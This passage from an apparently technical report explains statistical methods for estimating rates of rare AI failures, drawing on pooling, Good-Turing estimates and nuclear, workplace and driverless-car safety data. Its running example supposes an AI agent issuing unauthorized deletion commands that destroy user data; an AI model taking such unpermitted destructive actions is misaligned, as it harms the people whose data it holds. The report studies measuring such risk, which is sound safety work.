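This claim is too strong, though later papers often repeated it. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, point out that the condition requires a rule to work for every set of averages, when it needs to work only for those that can occur. In their counterexample, two series depend on one hidden factor f, and each has an expected value of 1 + 0.8f. Each series accounts for half of the expected total for any value of f, so splitting an unbiased forecast of the total in half gives unbiased forecasts for both series.

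The corrected result still requires that the members' expected values keep the same proportions as they rise and fall, and that the forecaster know those proportions. For AI failures, a new model may fail more or less often than the old one, but the mix of failures must stay the same.

Other methods avoid the bias and still use the total. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022) describes a 2021 method that leaves the forecast of the total unchanged and adjusts the members' separate forecasts to fit it. The simplest such adjustment would divide the gap between the total and the sum of the separate forecasts equally among the members. The tea shop's separate forecasts of 52, 43.2 and 0.8 fall 24 short of the total of 120, so each tea would gain 8 packets. If all the original forecasts are unbiased, the gap is zero on average and the adjustment adds no bias. But nettle tea,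 which sells about one packet a month, now has a forecast of 8.8. Errors this large make an estimate for a rare event of little use, even if they average out to zero.

### Why squared error favours low estimates

Squared error is a common way to weigh bias against variance. *Comparisons of aggregate variable forecasts using aggregate and disaggregate models* (1983) recommends it for choosing between a direct forecast of a total and the sum of separate forecasts. For rare failures, however, it can give the more dangerous mistake the smaller error. In the table, the split's error is 0.47 when deletions are three times as common as the developer thinks, and 6.1, or 13 times as large, when they are a third as common. The first mistake is more dangerous because the developer may release a model that deletes data three times as often as expected.

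Because an estimate can't be lower than zero, an underestimate is wrong by at most 100% of the true rate and has a relative squared error of at most 1, while an overestimate can be wrong by any amount. A developer who estimated every rare failure's rate as zero would have a relative squared error of exactly 1 each time, which is lower than the direct count's 2.5 in the example.

The log score is better in this respect. It requires the forecaster to give a probability for each possible count, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the count that occurs. Someone who says a failure is impossible gets an infinite penalty the first time it happens. For a Poisson forecast with mean μ when the true mean is λ, the average penalty, beyond what a perfect forecast would incur, is

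λ ln(λ/μ) − λ + μ

The developer's estimate is 2 deletions in 100,000 runs. If the truth is 6, the extra penalty under the log score over that many runs is 2.6, and if the truth is 0.67, it is 0.6. The penalty for underestimating, the dangerous mistake, is now about four times the penalty for overestimating, the harmless one. For a fixed true rate, though, a forecast three times too high still gets about twice the penalty of one three times too low. With squared error and no chance variation, it would get nine times the penalty.

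A more direct check is coverage, which is how often the upper bounds hold. A 95% upper bound should be above the true rate 95% of the time. From 5 deletions in 500 failures, the standard upper bound on the share is 2.1%, which puts the deletion rate below 4.2 in 100,000 if the total is exact. If the developer could repeat this with fresh sets of 500 old failures, the bound would hold 96% of the time when the old share is right, and always when the true share is a third of the old one. When the true share is three times the old one, the bound would hold only 7% of the time. Coverage therefore reveals underestimates, which squared error penalizes only lightly.

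Measuring coverage, or how often the bounds hold, requires many failure modes, each with enough later exposure to show its actual rate. High coverage can also result from excessive caution, because a bound of 100% always holds. Among methods whose bounds hold as often as they should, the one with the lowest bounds is the most useful.

Forecasting research offers few such checks of grouped forecasts. Most of the studies that Babai and colleagues review evaluate single-number forecasts, although companies need the whole range of likely demand to decide how much spare stock to hold. As an exception, Willemain and co-authors tested the entire forecast distribution in a 2004 study of more than 28,000 products, many with intermittent demand. They calculated the probability that the forecast had given to demand at or below the level that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities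 should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. However, they studied grouping over time and did not test splitting by share.

### When is a member's own forecast better?

Sales forecasters usually have to choose between a member's own history and a split based on the history of the same group. *Aggregation and Proration in Forecasting* (Shlifer and Wolff, 1979) gives conditions under which a market segment's own forecast is better than a share of the forecast for the whole market. *Non-stationary Demand Forecasting by Cross-Sectional Aggregation* (Rostami-Tabar, Babai and colleagues, 2015) summarises these conditions as depending on the number of segments, their size and how far ahead the forecast looks. The segment's own forecast is better for small segments, and the two do equally well for large ones.

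For rare failures, which are the smallest segments, Shlifer and Wolff's result is mainly a reason not to split when the share comes from the same few cases as the direct count. If both forecasts use the same sales history, the split has no further evidence about the segment, and it brings in errors from all the other segments. A developer who takes the share from 500 failures of earlier models does have further evidence.

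Wanke, Mendes and Arkader, in *Variance of the forecasting error*, showed mathematically that whether it is better to split the total or forecast a product separately depends on the product's share of total sales, its correlation with the other products, and its variability relative to theirs. They review conflicting evidence on correlation. In a 1997 study of more than 15,000 series, Gordon and co-authors found that separate forecasts were more accurate in 75% of cases, but that splitting did better when products were negatively correlated, meaning that one tended to sell more when the others sold less. Lapide, by contrast, advised in 1998 that forecasters split only when all the products are growing, shrinking or holding steady together.

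The two may have had different kinds of negative correlation in mind. If customers switch between green and mint tea at random from week to week, the changes cancel in the total and the long-run shares stay the same, which favours splitting. If a new mint tea is steadily taking customers from green, the total is just as steady but last year's shares are wrong, so a steady total is no evidence that the shares are steady.

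## Can partial pooling give a rate for a failure never yet seen?

Partial pooling estimates a failure mode's rate as a weighted average of its own observed rate and its family's average, with more weight on its own data as they accumulate. A failure that has never occurred therefore gets a rate between zero and the family average. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the failure modes in the family differ in rate, which is difficult to measure.

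### The Poisson-gamma model

Suppose that one failure mode has an unknown rate λ, and testers see it Y times in S runs. The standard model for partial pooling of counts has two parts. The count is Poisson with mean λS, as before. The rate is a random draw from a gamma distribution, which describes how rates vary across the family. The density of this distribution is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

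Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². It is the prior, meaning what the developer believes about λ before the test. Bayes' rule says to multiply it by the probability of the observed count, which is proportional to λ^Y × e^(−Sλ). The result is the posterior, the distribution after the test:

λ^(a+Y−1) × e^(−(b+S)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + Y in place of a and b + S in place of b. Its mean is the new estimate of the rate:

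(a + Y) / (b + S)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier test with a failures in b runs. The estimate is also a weighted average of the mode's own rate and the family's:

w × (Y/S) + (1 − w) × (a/b), where w = S/(b + S)

If b is 25,000, the failure mode's own record gets a weight of 44% after 20,000 test runs and 91% after 250,000.

The number of failures in the next n runs follows a negative binomial distribution with mean m = n(a + Y)/(b + S) and variance m + m²/(a + Y). A Poisson forecast would have variance m. The extra term, m²/(a + Y), reflects uncertainty about the rate and is large when both a and Y are small.

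### Three priors with the same average

In the running example, the developer's pooled estimate from old logs was 2 deletions in 100,000 runs, and the new test found none in 20,000. The table gives rates per 100,000 runs under three priors, each with a mean of 2.

| a | b, in runs | Estimate after no deletions | 95% upper bound | Chance of a deletion in the next 100,000 runs | Estimate if there had been one deletion |
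|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 15% | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 44% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 250,000 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 79% | 2.2 |

The highest estimate is almost five times the lowest, even though the priors have the same mean and the data are the same. The difference comes from how much the rates are assumed to vary within the family (their relative variance is 1/a). With a = 5, 90% of the failure modes have rates between 0.8 and 3.7 in 100,000. A clean test of 20,000 runs would be unsurprising at any of these rates, so it barely changes the estimate. With a = 0.1, half of the modes have rates below about 1 in 8 million, and a few common ones account for most of the average. A clean test then makes it more likely that deletion is one of the many rare modes, so the estimate falls much further.

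The prior with a = 5 gives the old logs full weight. The 500 old failures, five of which were deletions, correspond to 250,000 runs at a rate of 200 failures per 100,000 runs. A developer who thinks the new model may differ from the old ones should give those five deletions less weight by using a smaller a and b.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives a medical example of the same sensitivity. A dye used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. Even at the old dye's rate, only 0.25 reactions would be expected, so seeing none is weak evidence that the new dye is safer. But if the prior has the old dye's rate as its mean and the weight of 28 patients, the estimated rate for the new dye falls from 15 in 10,000 to 2.2 in 10,000.

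Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem. Statisticians commonly use several such priors for a probability. The choice among them hardly matters with most data, but they can give very different answers when the count is zero.

### Repairing a share of zero

The parallel model for shares starts with the number of failures of every mode. If the total is fixed and each failure belongs to one mode, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, the extension of coin tossing to more than two outcomes. The usual prior for a set of shares that must add up to 1 is the Dirichlet distribution. In its simplest form, it treats all J modes alike and has a single parameter a. After K failures, Y of them of the mode in question, the estimated share is

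(a + Y) / (Ja + K)

With a = 0.5, this formula adds half a failure to each mode, as the previous section did to get a rate of 1.1 in 100,000 for an unseen mode. The table above shows the same rate for the gamma prior with a = 0.5.

The agreement is not a coincidence. If every mode has its own gamma-distributed rate, with the same a and b, then dividing each rate by the sum of them all gives shares with exactly this Dirichlet distribution. For modes tested on the same runs, the Poisson-gamma estimate equals the estimated total times the smoothed share:

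(Ja + K)/(b + S) × (a + Y)/(Ja + K) = (a + Y)/(b + S)

Partial pooling is thus a form of aggregate-and-distribute in which every mode has a nonzero share. It also gives a meaning to the added fraction of a failure, which is the parameter *a* that describes how much the modes differ.

### Estimating the spread from other failure modes

The developer can use the counts of the other modes to work out which a is right, since the zero count for deletions isn't enough. The family of 100 modes had 40 failures in 20,000 runs, an average of 2 in 100,000 per mode. In the Poisson-gamma model, the chance that a mode has a count of zero is (b/(b + S))^a. This gives about 85 unseen modes if a is 0.1, 75 if it is 0.5, and 68 if it is 5. A smaller a means the rates differ more, so fewer modes account for the 40 failures and more go unseen.

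Chance would typically move the number of unseen modes up or down by about four or five. A family of 100 modes can therefore distinguish a = 0.1 from a = 5 fairly well, but often can't distinguish a = 0.5 from a = 5. In practice, a statistician would use all the counts and choose the a and b that make those counts most probable. This method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data.

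*Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes* (Quigley, Bedford and Walls) did this for 59 possible causes of UK passenger train derailments, 54% of which had not occurred in six years. The best-fitting a was 0.43, and b was about 0.6 billion train miles. For a cause with no derailments in 1.54 billion miles, these values give a rate of 0.20 per billion miles, compared with an average of 0.72 for all causes.

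However, the 95% confidence region for a and b included values of b from 0.3 to 2.5 billion miles. If the average stays at 0.72, the estimate for the unseen cause would rise from 0.12 to 0.45 across that range. Quigley and colleagues warn that intervals that treat the fitted prior as exact are too narrow unless the family is very large.

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, make the same objection and recommend putting a prior on a and b as well, so that the final estimate reflects uncertainty about them. They also say this makes almost no difference in the gamma-Poisson method that drug regulators have long used to find combinations of a drug and a side effect reported more often than expected. With thousands of drugs and side effects, the data determine the prior very precisely. A developer with 100 failure modes, most of them unseen, is closer to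 the railway's position.

### A test on simulated airline routes

Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, tested the Poisson-gamma model on simulated airline demand. Each simulation had 400 markets, such as routes, whose rates came from a gamma distribution with a = 1.2. Each market had roughly one, two or three units of exposure (for example, flights on sale) a day, and demand varied by day of the week. The methods used 14 days of data to forecast each of the next 28 days. Gudavadze ran 30 simulations for each of three average rates.

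The table shows the results for an average rate of 0.15 requests per unit of exposure. The log score is the penalty from the previous section, averaged over all forecasts. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Log score | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling (one rate for all markets) | 0.585 | 0.362 |
| Separate estimates | 0.731 | 0.304 |
| Partial pooling, fixed prior | 0.530 | 0.324 |
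| Partial pooling, prior fitted to the markets | 0.525 | 0.316 |

Partial pooling with a fitted prior had the best log score at this rate, 10% lower than that of complete pooling and 28% lower than that of separate estimates. It also scored better than complete pooling when the average rate was 0.08 (0.355 against 0.381) and when it was 0.30 (0.770 against 0.909).

Separate estimates did badly on the log score because they gave markets with no past requests a rate of zero. With these settings, about a quarter of the markets would have had no requests in the 14 days. Any later request in one of those markets would have led to an infinite penalty, so Gudavadze replaced the zeros with a negligible positive number. The score of 0.731 therefore depends partly on that number.

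The separate estimates nevertheless had a slightly lower absolute error at all three rates. Like squared error, absolute error can favour estimates that are too low, because a sparse market gets no requests on most days.

Fitting the prior to the markets scored only slightly better than using a fixed prior with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, although the fixed prior's mean of 1 request per unit was far too high. The fixed prior counted for only half a unit of exposure, so even two weeks of data outweighed it. But as in the M5 competition, methods with nearly equal scores can give quite different rates. For a market with one unit of exposure a day and no requests in 14 days, the fixed prior gives a rate of 0.034, and the distribution that generated the data gives 0.055.

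Gudavadze also tested a correction for overdispersion, which occurs when daily counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. For example, a conference may bring several requests at once. The correction compares the squared forecast errors with what the Poisson model predicts, and uses the excess to widen the forecasts without changing their means. It improved the log score from 0.552 to 0.529 when overdispersion was strong, but made almost no difference when it was mild. A similar correction would be useful for AI agents if one faulty tool can cause a burst of failures.

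The study used simulated airline data, with rates drawn from a gamma distribution, as the method assumes, which favours partial pooling. It also had more data on each market than a developer would have on a rare failure. The expected number of requests in a typical market over the 14 days was about three at the middle rate and nearly two at the lowest, compared with only 0.4 expected deletions in the developer's 20,000 runs. Gudavadze recommends testing the method on real booking requests before drawing conclusions about airline operations.

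Partial pooling has done well on some real AI data, though not on rare events. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used it to predict how 1,394 people would score AI answers from 0 to 100. People differ in how high they score and how much of the scale they use. The typical error was 25.5 points when everyone shared one conversion from a model's score to a human score, 23.7 when each person had their own, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Most of the gain came from giving each person their own conversion, which was possible because nearly everyone had given at least six scores. Researchers have also fitted hierarchical models, which use partial pooling, to AI evaluations.

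### Does a catastrophic failure belong in the family?

Partial pooling requires the failure modes to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the counts, the developer has no reason to expect a higher rate for one mode than for another. The modes can still have very different rates, and they can differ in severity.

A catastrophic failure mode may well not meet this condition. Developers train models hardest against the worst failures, and may also add permission checks and monitors to prevent them. A catastrophe may also require several things to go wrong in sequence. These are all reasons to expect a lower rate than for an ordinary failure, so the family's average would pull the estimate too high. But a model may also have few opportunities to cause some kinds of serious harm in a test and many in real use, in which case both the family's rate and the clean record would be misleadingly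 low.

One reply is that the modes only need to be exchangeable after the developer has accounted for the known differences. A covariate is a measured feature that helps predict the rate, such as whether developers trained the model against that failure. Suppose that modes the model was trained against have, on average, a quarter of the rate of the others. The prior mean for deletions would then be 0.5 in 100,000 instead of 2. With a = 0.5, the estimate after 20,000 clean runs would be 0.4 in 100,000 instead of 1.1. Polson and colleagues describe an extension of the drug-safety model that uses drug class, type of side effect and time as covariates.

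Another option is to divide the family into subfamilies, each with its own prior. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) does this for power sources that may suddenly disconnect from an electricity grid. It sorts them into six classes, including nuclear plants, wind farms and undersea or overland links to other grids. A wind farm with no disconnections in four years gets a positive rate that depends mostly on the prior for wind farms. One link with 53 disconnections gets a rate that depends almost entirely on its own record.

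These remedies work only if the relevant subfamily has some observed failures. Suppose the developer puts ten kinds of irreversible failure in a group of their own, and none of them occurs in 20,000 runs. The best-fitting average for the group is then zero, and so is the estimate for each member. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 15 in 100,000 for the group's combined rate, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among the members. To get a positive estimate, the developer needs a prior from other models, expert judgement or a wider family, and has to justify applying it. A narrow family makes exchangeability more plausible but provides less data.

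The gamma prior also assumes that every failure is possible. Some may not be, for example because the model lacks a necessary tool. To allow for side effects that a drug never causes, *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) multiplies the estimate at a count of zero by the chance that the true rate is above zero. If the developer thinks, after the test, that there is a 40% chance the model can't delete data, the estimate falls from 1.1 to 0.7 in 100,000.

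### The total probability of unseen failures

So far the developer has had a list of failure modes. But some failures may be missing from it because nobody has thought of them. It is still possible to estimate the chance that the next run will reveal a new failure mode, using a method that *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate is

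(number of failure modes seen exactly once) / (number of runs)

To see why it works, suppose a mode occurs with probability p in each run. The chance that it stays unseen for n runs and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n runs is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Divided by n, this is p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same as the first expression. If we sum both over all modes, the expected number of modes seen exactly once, divided by n, is therefore almost equal to the expected total probability of the unseen modes.

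Suppose 17 failure modes appeared exactly once in the 20,000 runs. The Good-Turing estimate of the combined rate of unseen failure modes is then 17/20,000, or 85 in 100,000. The observed failure rate was 200 in 100,000, so more than 40% of future failures would be of kinds that the test never found.

Good-Turing estimates can be unreliable in small samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Three answers appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% assumed in the example. If one of those three had appeared twice, the estimate would have been about 13%.

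Larger samples help, but the general guarantees are loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result that gives the estimate from 20,000 runs a 95% chance of being within about 3,600 in 100,000 of the truth, a margin about 40 times the estimate. The actual error will usually be much smaller. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of this total can have a small relative error for every possible distribution.

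The developer's larger difficulty is that the total can't be divided among the unseen modes. The 85 in 100,000 could be 17 failure modes at 5 in 100,000 each, or 8,500 at 0.01 in 100,000 each. Even their average rate is unknown without a complete list of modes. If exactly 75 modes on such a list remain unseen, the average is 1.1 in 100,000, which agrees with the Poisson-gamma estimate for a = 0.5. Using that average for deletion requires the same exchangeability assumption as before.

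A bound on the rate of the most common unseen failure does not require splitting the total. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of the rule of three for M possible modes. After n runs, with 95% confidence, none of the unseen modes has a rate above ln(M/0.05)/n. For 100 modes and 20,000 runs, the bound is 38 in 100,000, compared with 15 in 100,000 for a single mode chosen in advance. The paper also gives bounds for when the number of possible modes is unknown, which have to use the observed counts.

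Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, applied the idea of an unseen total to coding agents. They developed an upper bound on the chance that the next session shows a failure mode not yet seen. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing once it is low enough. They tested it on sessions drawn at random from about 5,000 real ones, in which an AI judge had identified failures and software had grouped them into 538 modes. The chance of an unseen mode started at around 15% per session, and it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance had fallen below 10%. That limit is thousands of times higher than the deletion rate in the running example.

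Their bound was tighter than two based on the Good-Turing estimate, but it depends on what counts as a new failure mode. If the software had split the failures into narrower groups, more of them would have been new. The bound also weights every unseen failure equally, so a low total could still include a catastrophic one.

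## What has pooling and splitting done for rare failures in safety engineering?

Engineers in nuclear power, workplace safety and driverless cars have all estimated the rates of rare accidents from more common events. The shares they used were most reliable when something physical kept them steady, and least reliable when the common and rare events had different causes.

### One nuclear plant and the whole industry

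A nuclear plant's backup pumps and generators seldom fail, so its own records rarely contain enough failures to give a reliable rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore pools the records of many plants. In 2007 it published averages for about 50 types of component, using the methods in the handbook NUREG/CR-6823. Idaho National Laboratory's 2020 update, *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, gives each rate as a gamma distribution. An analyst can use that distribution as the prior for one plant and combine it with the plant's own failure count, as in the Poisson-gamma model.

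O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats the update's caution that analysts should first check that the prior is consistent with the plant's data. Suppose the prior for a pump has a = 0.5 and b = 25,000 hours, which gives an average of 2 failures in 100,000 hours. If a plant has three failures in 20,000 hours, the analyst should question whether the prior fits, because it gives three or more failures only a 3% chance. A record of no failures in the same period has a 75% chance, so it passes the check. But a pump with three times the average rate would also have no failures 30% of the time, so the check is weak when failures are rare.

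### Failures that disable every backup at once

A second generator is little help if the same fault disables both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more components fail within a short time because of a shared cause, such as a bad maintenance procedure. A single plant has too few of these failures for analysts to estimate their probability directly, so analysts use the alpha-factor model, which is a form of aggregate-and-distribute.

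The shares are the alpha factors. In a group of m identical components, let n(k) be the number of failure events that disabled exactly k of them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give the formula

α(k) = n(k) / [n(1) + n(2) + … + n(m)]

The total is Q, the probability that any one component fails when needed. If the plant tests its components in turn, the probability that a shared cause disables a particular set of k components is

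Q(k) = α(k) × Q / C(m − 1, k − 1)

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of size k that include a given component. For a pair of generators it is 1, so the formula is simply the share times the total. If the plant tests both generators together, each test has two chances of producing a failure event, and the answer nearly doubles.

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, provide shares for emergency diesel generators that fail to start. From 2006 to 2020, the US data contain about 153 single failures and one joint failure. The prior, based on all types of component, counts as another 23 events, of which 0.47 were joint. The share for a pair is therefore

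(0.47 + 1) / (23 + 154) = 0.83%

Suppose a generator fails to start once in 400 attempts, or 250 times in 100,000. The table shows how often all the generators would fail together, per 100,000 attempts.

| | Two generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.6 | 0.0016 |
| Shared cause | 2.1 | 0.67 |

With shared causes included, adding a third generator makes a total loss about four times less likely, compared with 400 times if failures were independent. For two generators, the 90% interval for the share is wide, from 0.09% to 2.2%, which gives a shared-cause probability between 0.2 and 5.4 in 100,000.

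### Adjusting events from other plants

Plants have different numbers of generators, so analysts convert each event to the group size they are studying. The one joint failure disabled both generators of a pair. To use it for a group of three, analysts assume a 50% chance that a third generator would have failed too, so the event counts as half a double failure and half a triple failure. The estimate of 0.67 in 100,000 for three generators therefore depends on half an event and a prior. Before 2003, analysts assumed 85%, which would raise the estimate to about 1.0.

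Analysts also give an event less weight if the components were only partly degraded, if they failed some time apart, or if the shared cause is doubtful. Ma and Kvarfordt's data on steam valves that failed to close include three common-cause events, which with these adjustments count together as only about 0.01 of one failure of both valves in a pair.

A mistake about which plants to pool can matter even more. The original 2020 estimates for one type of steam-driven pump included plants that had only one such pump. A single pump can't fail jointly with another, so these plants added to the total but could never add a joint failure. The resulting share was 0.57%. When Ma and Kvarfordt kept only the five reactors with two or more of the pumps, the share rose to 2.05%. This is the generic prior, unchanged because none of those pumps had failed to start.

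### Did the nuclear shares stay the same?

Shares vary widely between types of component even in nuclear plants, which are a favourable setting for fixed shares. The plants use standard components for decades, and the industry collects failure reports in a common format. Ma and colleagues report that the average prior shares for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the generic ones, while those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times higher. A likely reason for the strainers' higher shares is that dirty water reaches all of them at once.

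The share of failures that are joint also depends on the cause. Joint failures of a pair make up 1.1% of all events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start, but 3.5% of those with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperatures. An analyst who knows the cause can use a more specific share, but has fewer events from which to estimate it. Ma and colleagues prefer shares by component type, partly because shares by cause mix data from dissimilar components.

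The shares have also changed over time. The generic share for a pair was 4.1% in data from 1991 to 2005 and 2.05% in data from 1997 to 2015. Diesel generators allow a rough test of the older share. From 2006 to 2020, they failed to start, take up load or keep running about 358 times. Applying the older share to that total would have given a forecast of about 15 joint failures, but the weighted count was 2.5. The forecast would have been almost six times too high even if the total had been predicted perfectly. A share taken from generators alone would probably have come closer.

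Joint failures of all kinds fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that this decline makes the shares harder to estimate and may require a new method. Analysts can include older events to get more data, but those events come from a period when joint failures were more common. Successive updates have moved the start of the data from 1980 to 2006, mostly to exclude those older events.

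### Heinrich's accident triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed a fixed ratio for accidents at work. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Diagrams of the ratio usually show a triangle with the major injury at the top.

Using Heinrich's ratio, a factory with 58 minor injuries a year might estimate that it has two major ones. It might also conclude that halving the minor injuries will halve the major ones, but this follows only if the ratio stays the same when managers act to reduce minor injuries. Heinrich's underlying records have not survived, so nobody can check the original ratio.

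The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes rates of workplace injury and death, which show that the severe share can change a great deal. The death rate, however, covers some workers that the injury rate leaves out.

| | 2009 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Between 2009 and 2023, the injury rate fell by a third but the death rate didn't fall. A forecaster who knew the 2023 injury rate and used the 2009 ratio of deaths to injuries would have predicted 2.3 deaths per 100,000 workers. Some of the fall in injuries may reflect less reporting, since managers rewarded for low injury counts have a reason not to record minor injuries, and deaths are much harder to leave out. If reporting did fall, the forecaster's total would be wrong as well as the share.

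The ratio probably changes mainly because minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. Strains from lifting are common but seldom kill anyone, while vehicle crashes account for more than a third of deaths at work. Better lifting equipment therefore reduces injuries without preventing many deaths. BP had the same problem at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had relied too much on its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. That rate measured accidents such as slips and falls, and gave little warning of an explosion.

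Minor accidents can still help identify dangerous sites, even if the ratio is too unstable to give a death rate. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that those with more of the less severe incidents were more likely to have a death later. Heinrich worded the ratio to cover only accidents of the same kind. The fatal share is probably steadier for falls from a roof than for all accidents together.

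### Estimating serious injuries from driverless-car crashes

Road deaths are so rare per mile that measuring their rate takes a very large number of miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. It would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of that size to within 20%.

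Minor crashes are far more common than serious ones, and engineers can use them to estimate how many serious injuries to expect. They first fit an injury-risk curve to records of past crashes. The curve gives the probability of serious injury in a crash, based on features such as the vehicle's change in speed and the direction of impact. Engineers then add up the probabilities for new crashes to get the expected number of serious injuries.

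Suppose that a fleet has 100 crashes, and that the curve gives these risks:

| Severity of impact | Crashes | Risk of serious injury | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Medium | 15 | 1% | 0.15 |
| High | 5 | 10% | 0.50 |
| All | 100 | | 0.73 |

If better software then prevents half of the low-severity crashes, the total falls from 100 to 60. A fixed share would lower the estimate by 40%, to 0.44, but the injury-risk curve would lower it only to 0.69. The curve avoids the triangle's main error because it accounts for changes in the mix of crashes.

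Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, used this kind of severity estimate early on. Schwall and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, described 47 collisions over 6.1 million miles, mostly with a human safety driver in the car. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 were simulations of what would have followed if the safety driver had not taken over. They classified each collision by its likely injuries and expected none of those injuries to be severe or life-threatening.

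The risk given an impact should be fairly stable because a human body tolerates the same forces whoever is driving. But the curve covers only the kinds of harm in the older records. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A curve based on the speed of the first impact would have missed the harm from dragging.

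Waymo has since driven enough miles to test fixed shares against a direct count of serious injuries. Its published figures cover 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025 and include about 77 crashes with any injury. On comparable roads, about 5.8% of human drivers' injury crashes involved a serious injury or death. Applying that share to Waymo's total predicts 4.5 serious crashes, and there were about two. This is a reasonably good forecast, since a Poisson count with a mean of 4.5 would be two or lower 17% of the time. For the same reason, the data can't yet show whether a smaller share of injury crashes are serious for Waymo than for human drivers.

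Counting was enough to show a large difference in the rate of serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 22 over the same distance, so Waymo had about 91% fewer. But deaths are still too rare to compare by counting. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million driverless miles. At the average US death rate, 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, with a 25% chance of none.

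Mandatory reporting helped make the total reliable. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes of driverless cars, while human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. Such differences in reporting can distort a comparison of shares. If a company reports every slight bump, the share of its crashes that are severe will look low even if its cars are no safer.

### Which of these conditions do AI systems meet?

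AI developers can measure totals more easily than most safety engineers can, because they can run the same model thousands of times, record everything it does, and sample hundreds of thousands of real conversations. But reporting outside these companies is less complete than it is for driverless cars or nuclear plants.

AI models change much faster than equipment such as diesel generators, which may serve for decades. Developers replace a model within months, and may train the new one specifically to avoid the old one's failures. The generic nuclear share took about a decade to halve, whereas the share for extremist content in OpenAI's figures for disallowed content nearly quadrupled from one model to the next. Long records of earlier models may therefore give a precise estimate of a share that no longer applies.

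Common causes are also harder to avoid. Two copies of a model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If one copy checks another's work, the share of errors that get past both could be far higher than the 0.83% for a pair of generators. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with redundant software that performs the same function. In 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could support estimates for digital control systems.

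AI has no general equivalent of the injury-risk curve, but one may be possible for some harms. Whether an unauthorized deletion destroys data permanently depends partly on permissions and backups, which don't change when the developer replaces the model. Suppose a model issues 50 unauthorized deletion commands in 100,000 runs, and 4% of such commands would reach files without a backup. The estimated rate of permanent loss is 2 in 100,000 runs. The developer can measure the 4% by replaying the commands in a copy of the system, without waiting for a real loss. A new model would still need a new estimate if it tended to delete different files.

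## Do evaluation tasks form families that can be pooled?

Pooling related tasks improves estimates of an AI model's average success rate, but there is much less evidence that it works for rare failures. Failures with the same label may have different causes, and an automated grader can raise far more false alarms than there are real failures.

### Runs, tasks and scenarios

Evaluation data have several levels. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "scenario" to mean a setting with its own tools, such as a bank's support desk. A test suite usually covers several scenarios. Each scenario contains many tasks, and testers run the model several times on each task because its behaviour varies.

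Suppose testers run M tasks N times each and average all the results. The variance of that average is

(τ² + s²) / M

Here, τ² is the variance between the tasks' true rates, and s² is the average chance variation in a single task's measured rate. For a task with true rate p, the chance variation is p(1 − p)/N. More runs per task reduce s² but not τ², while more tasks reduce the contribution of both.

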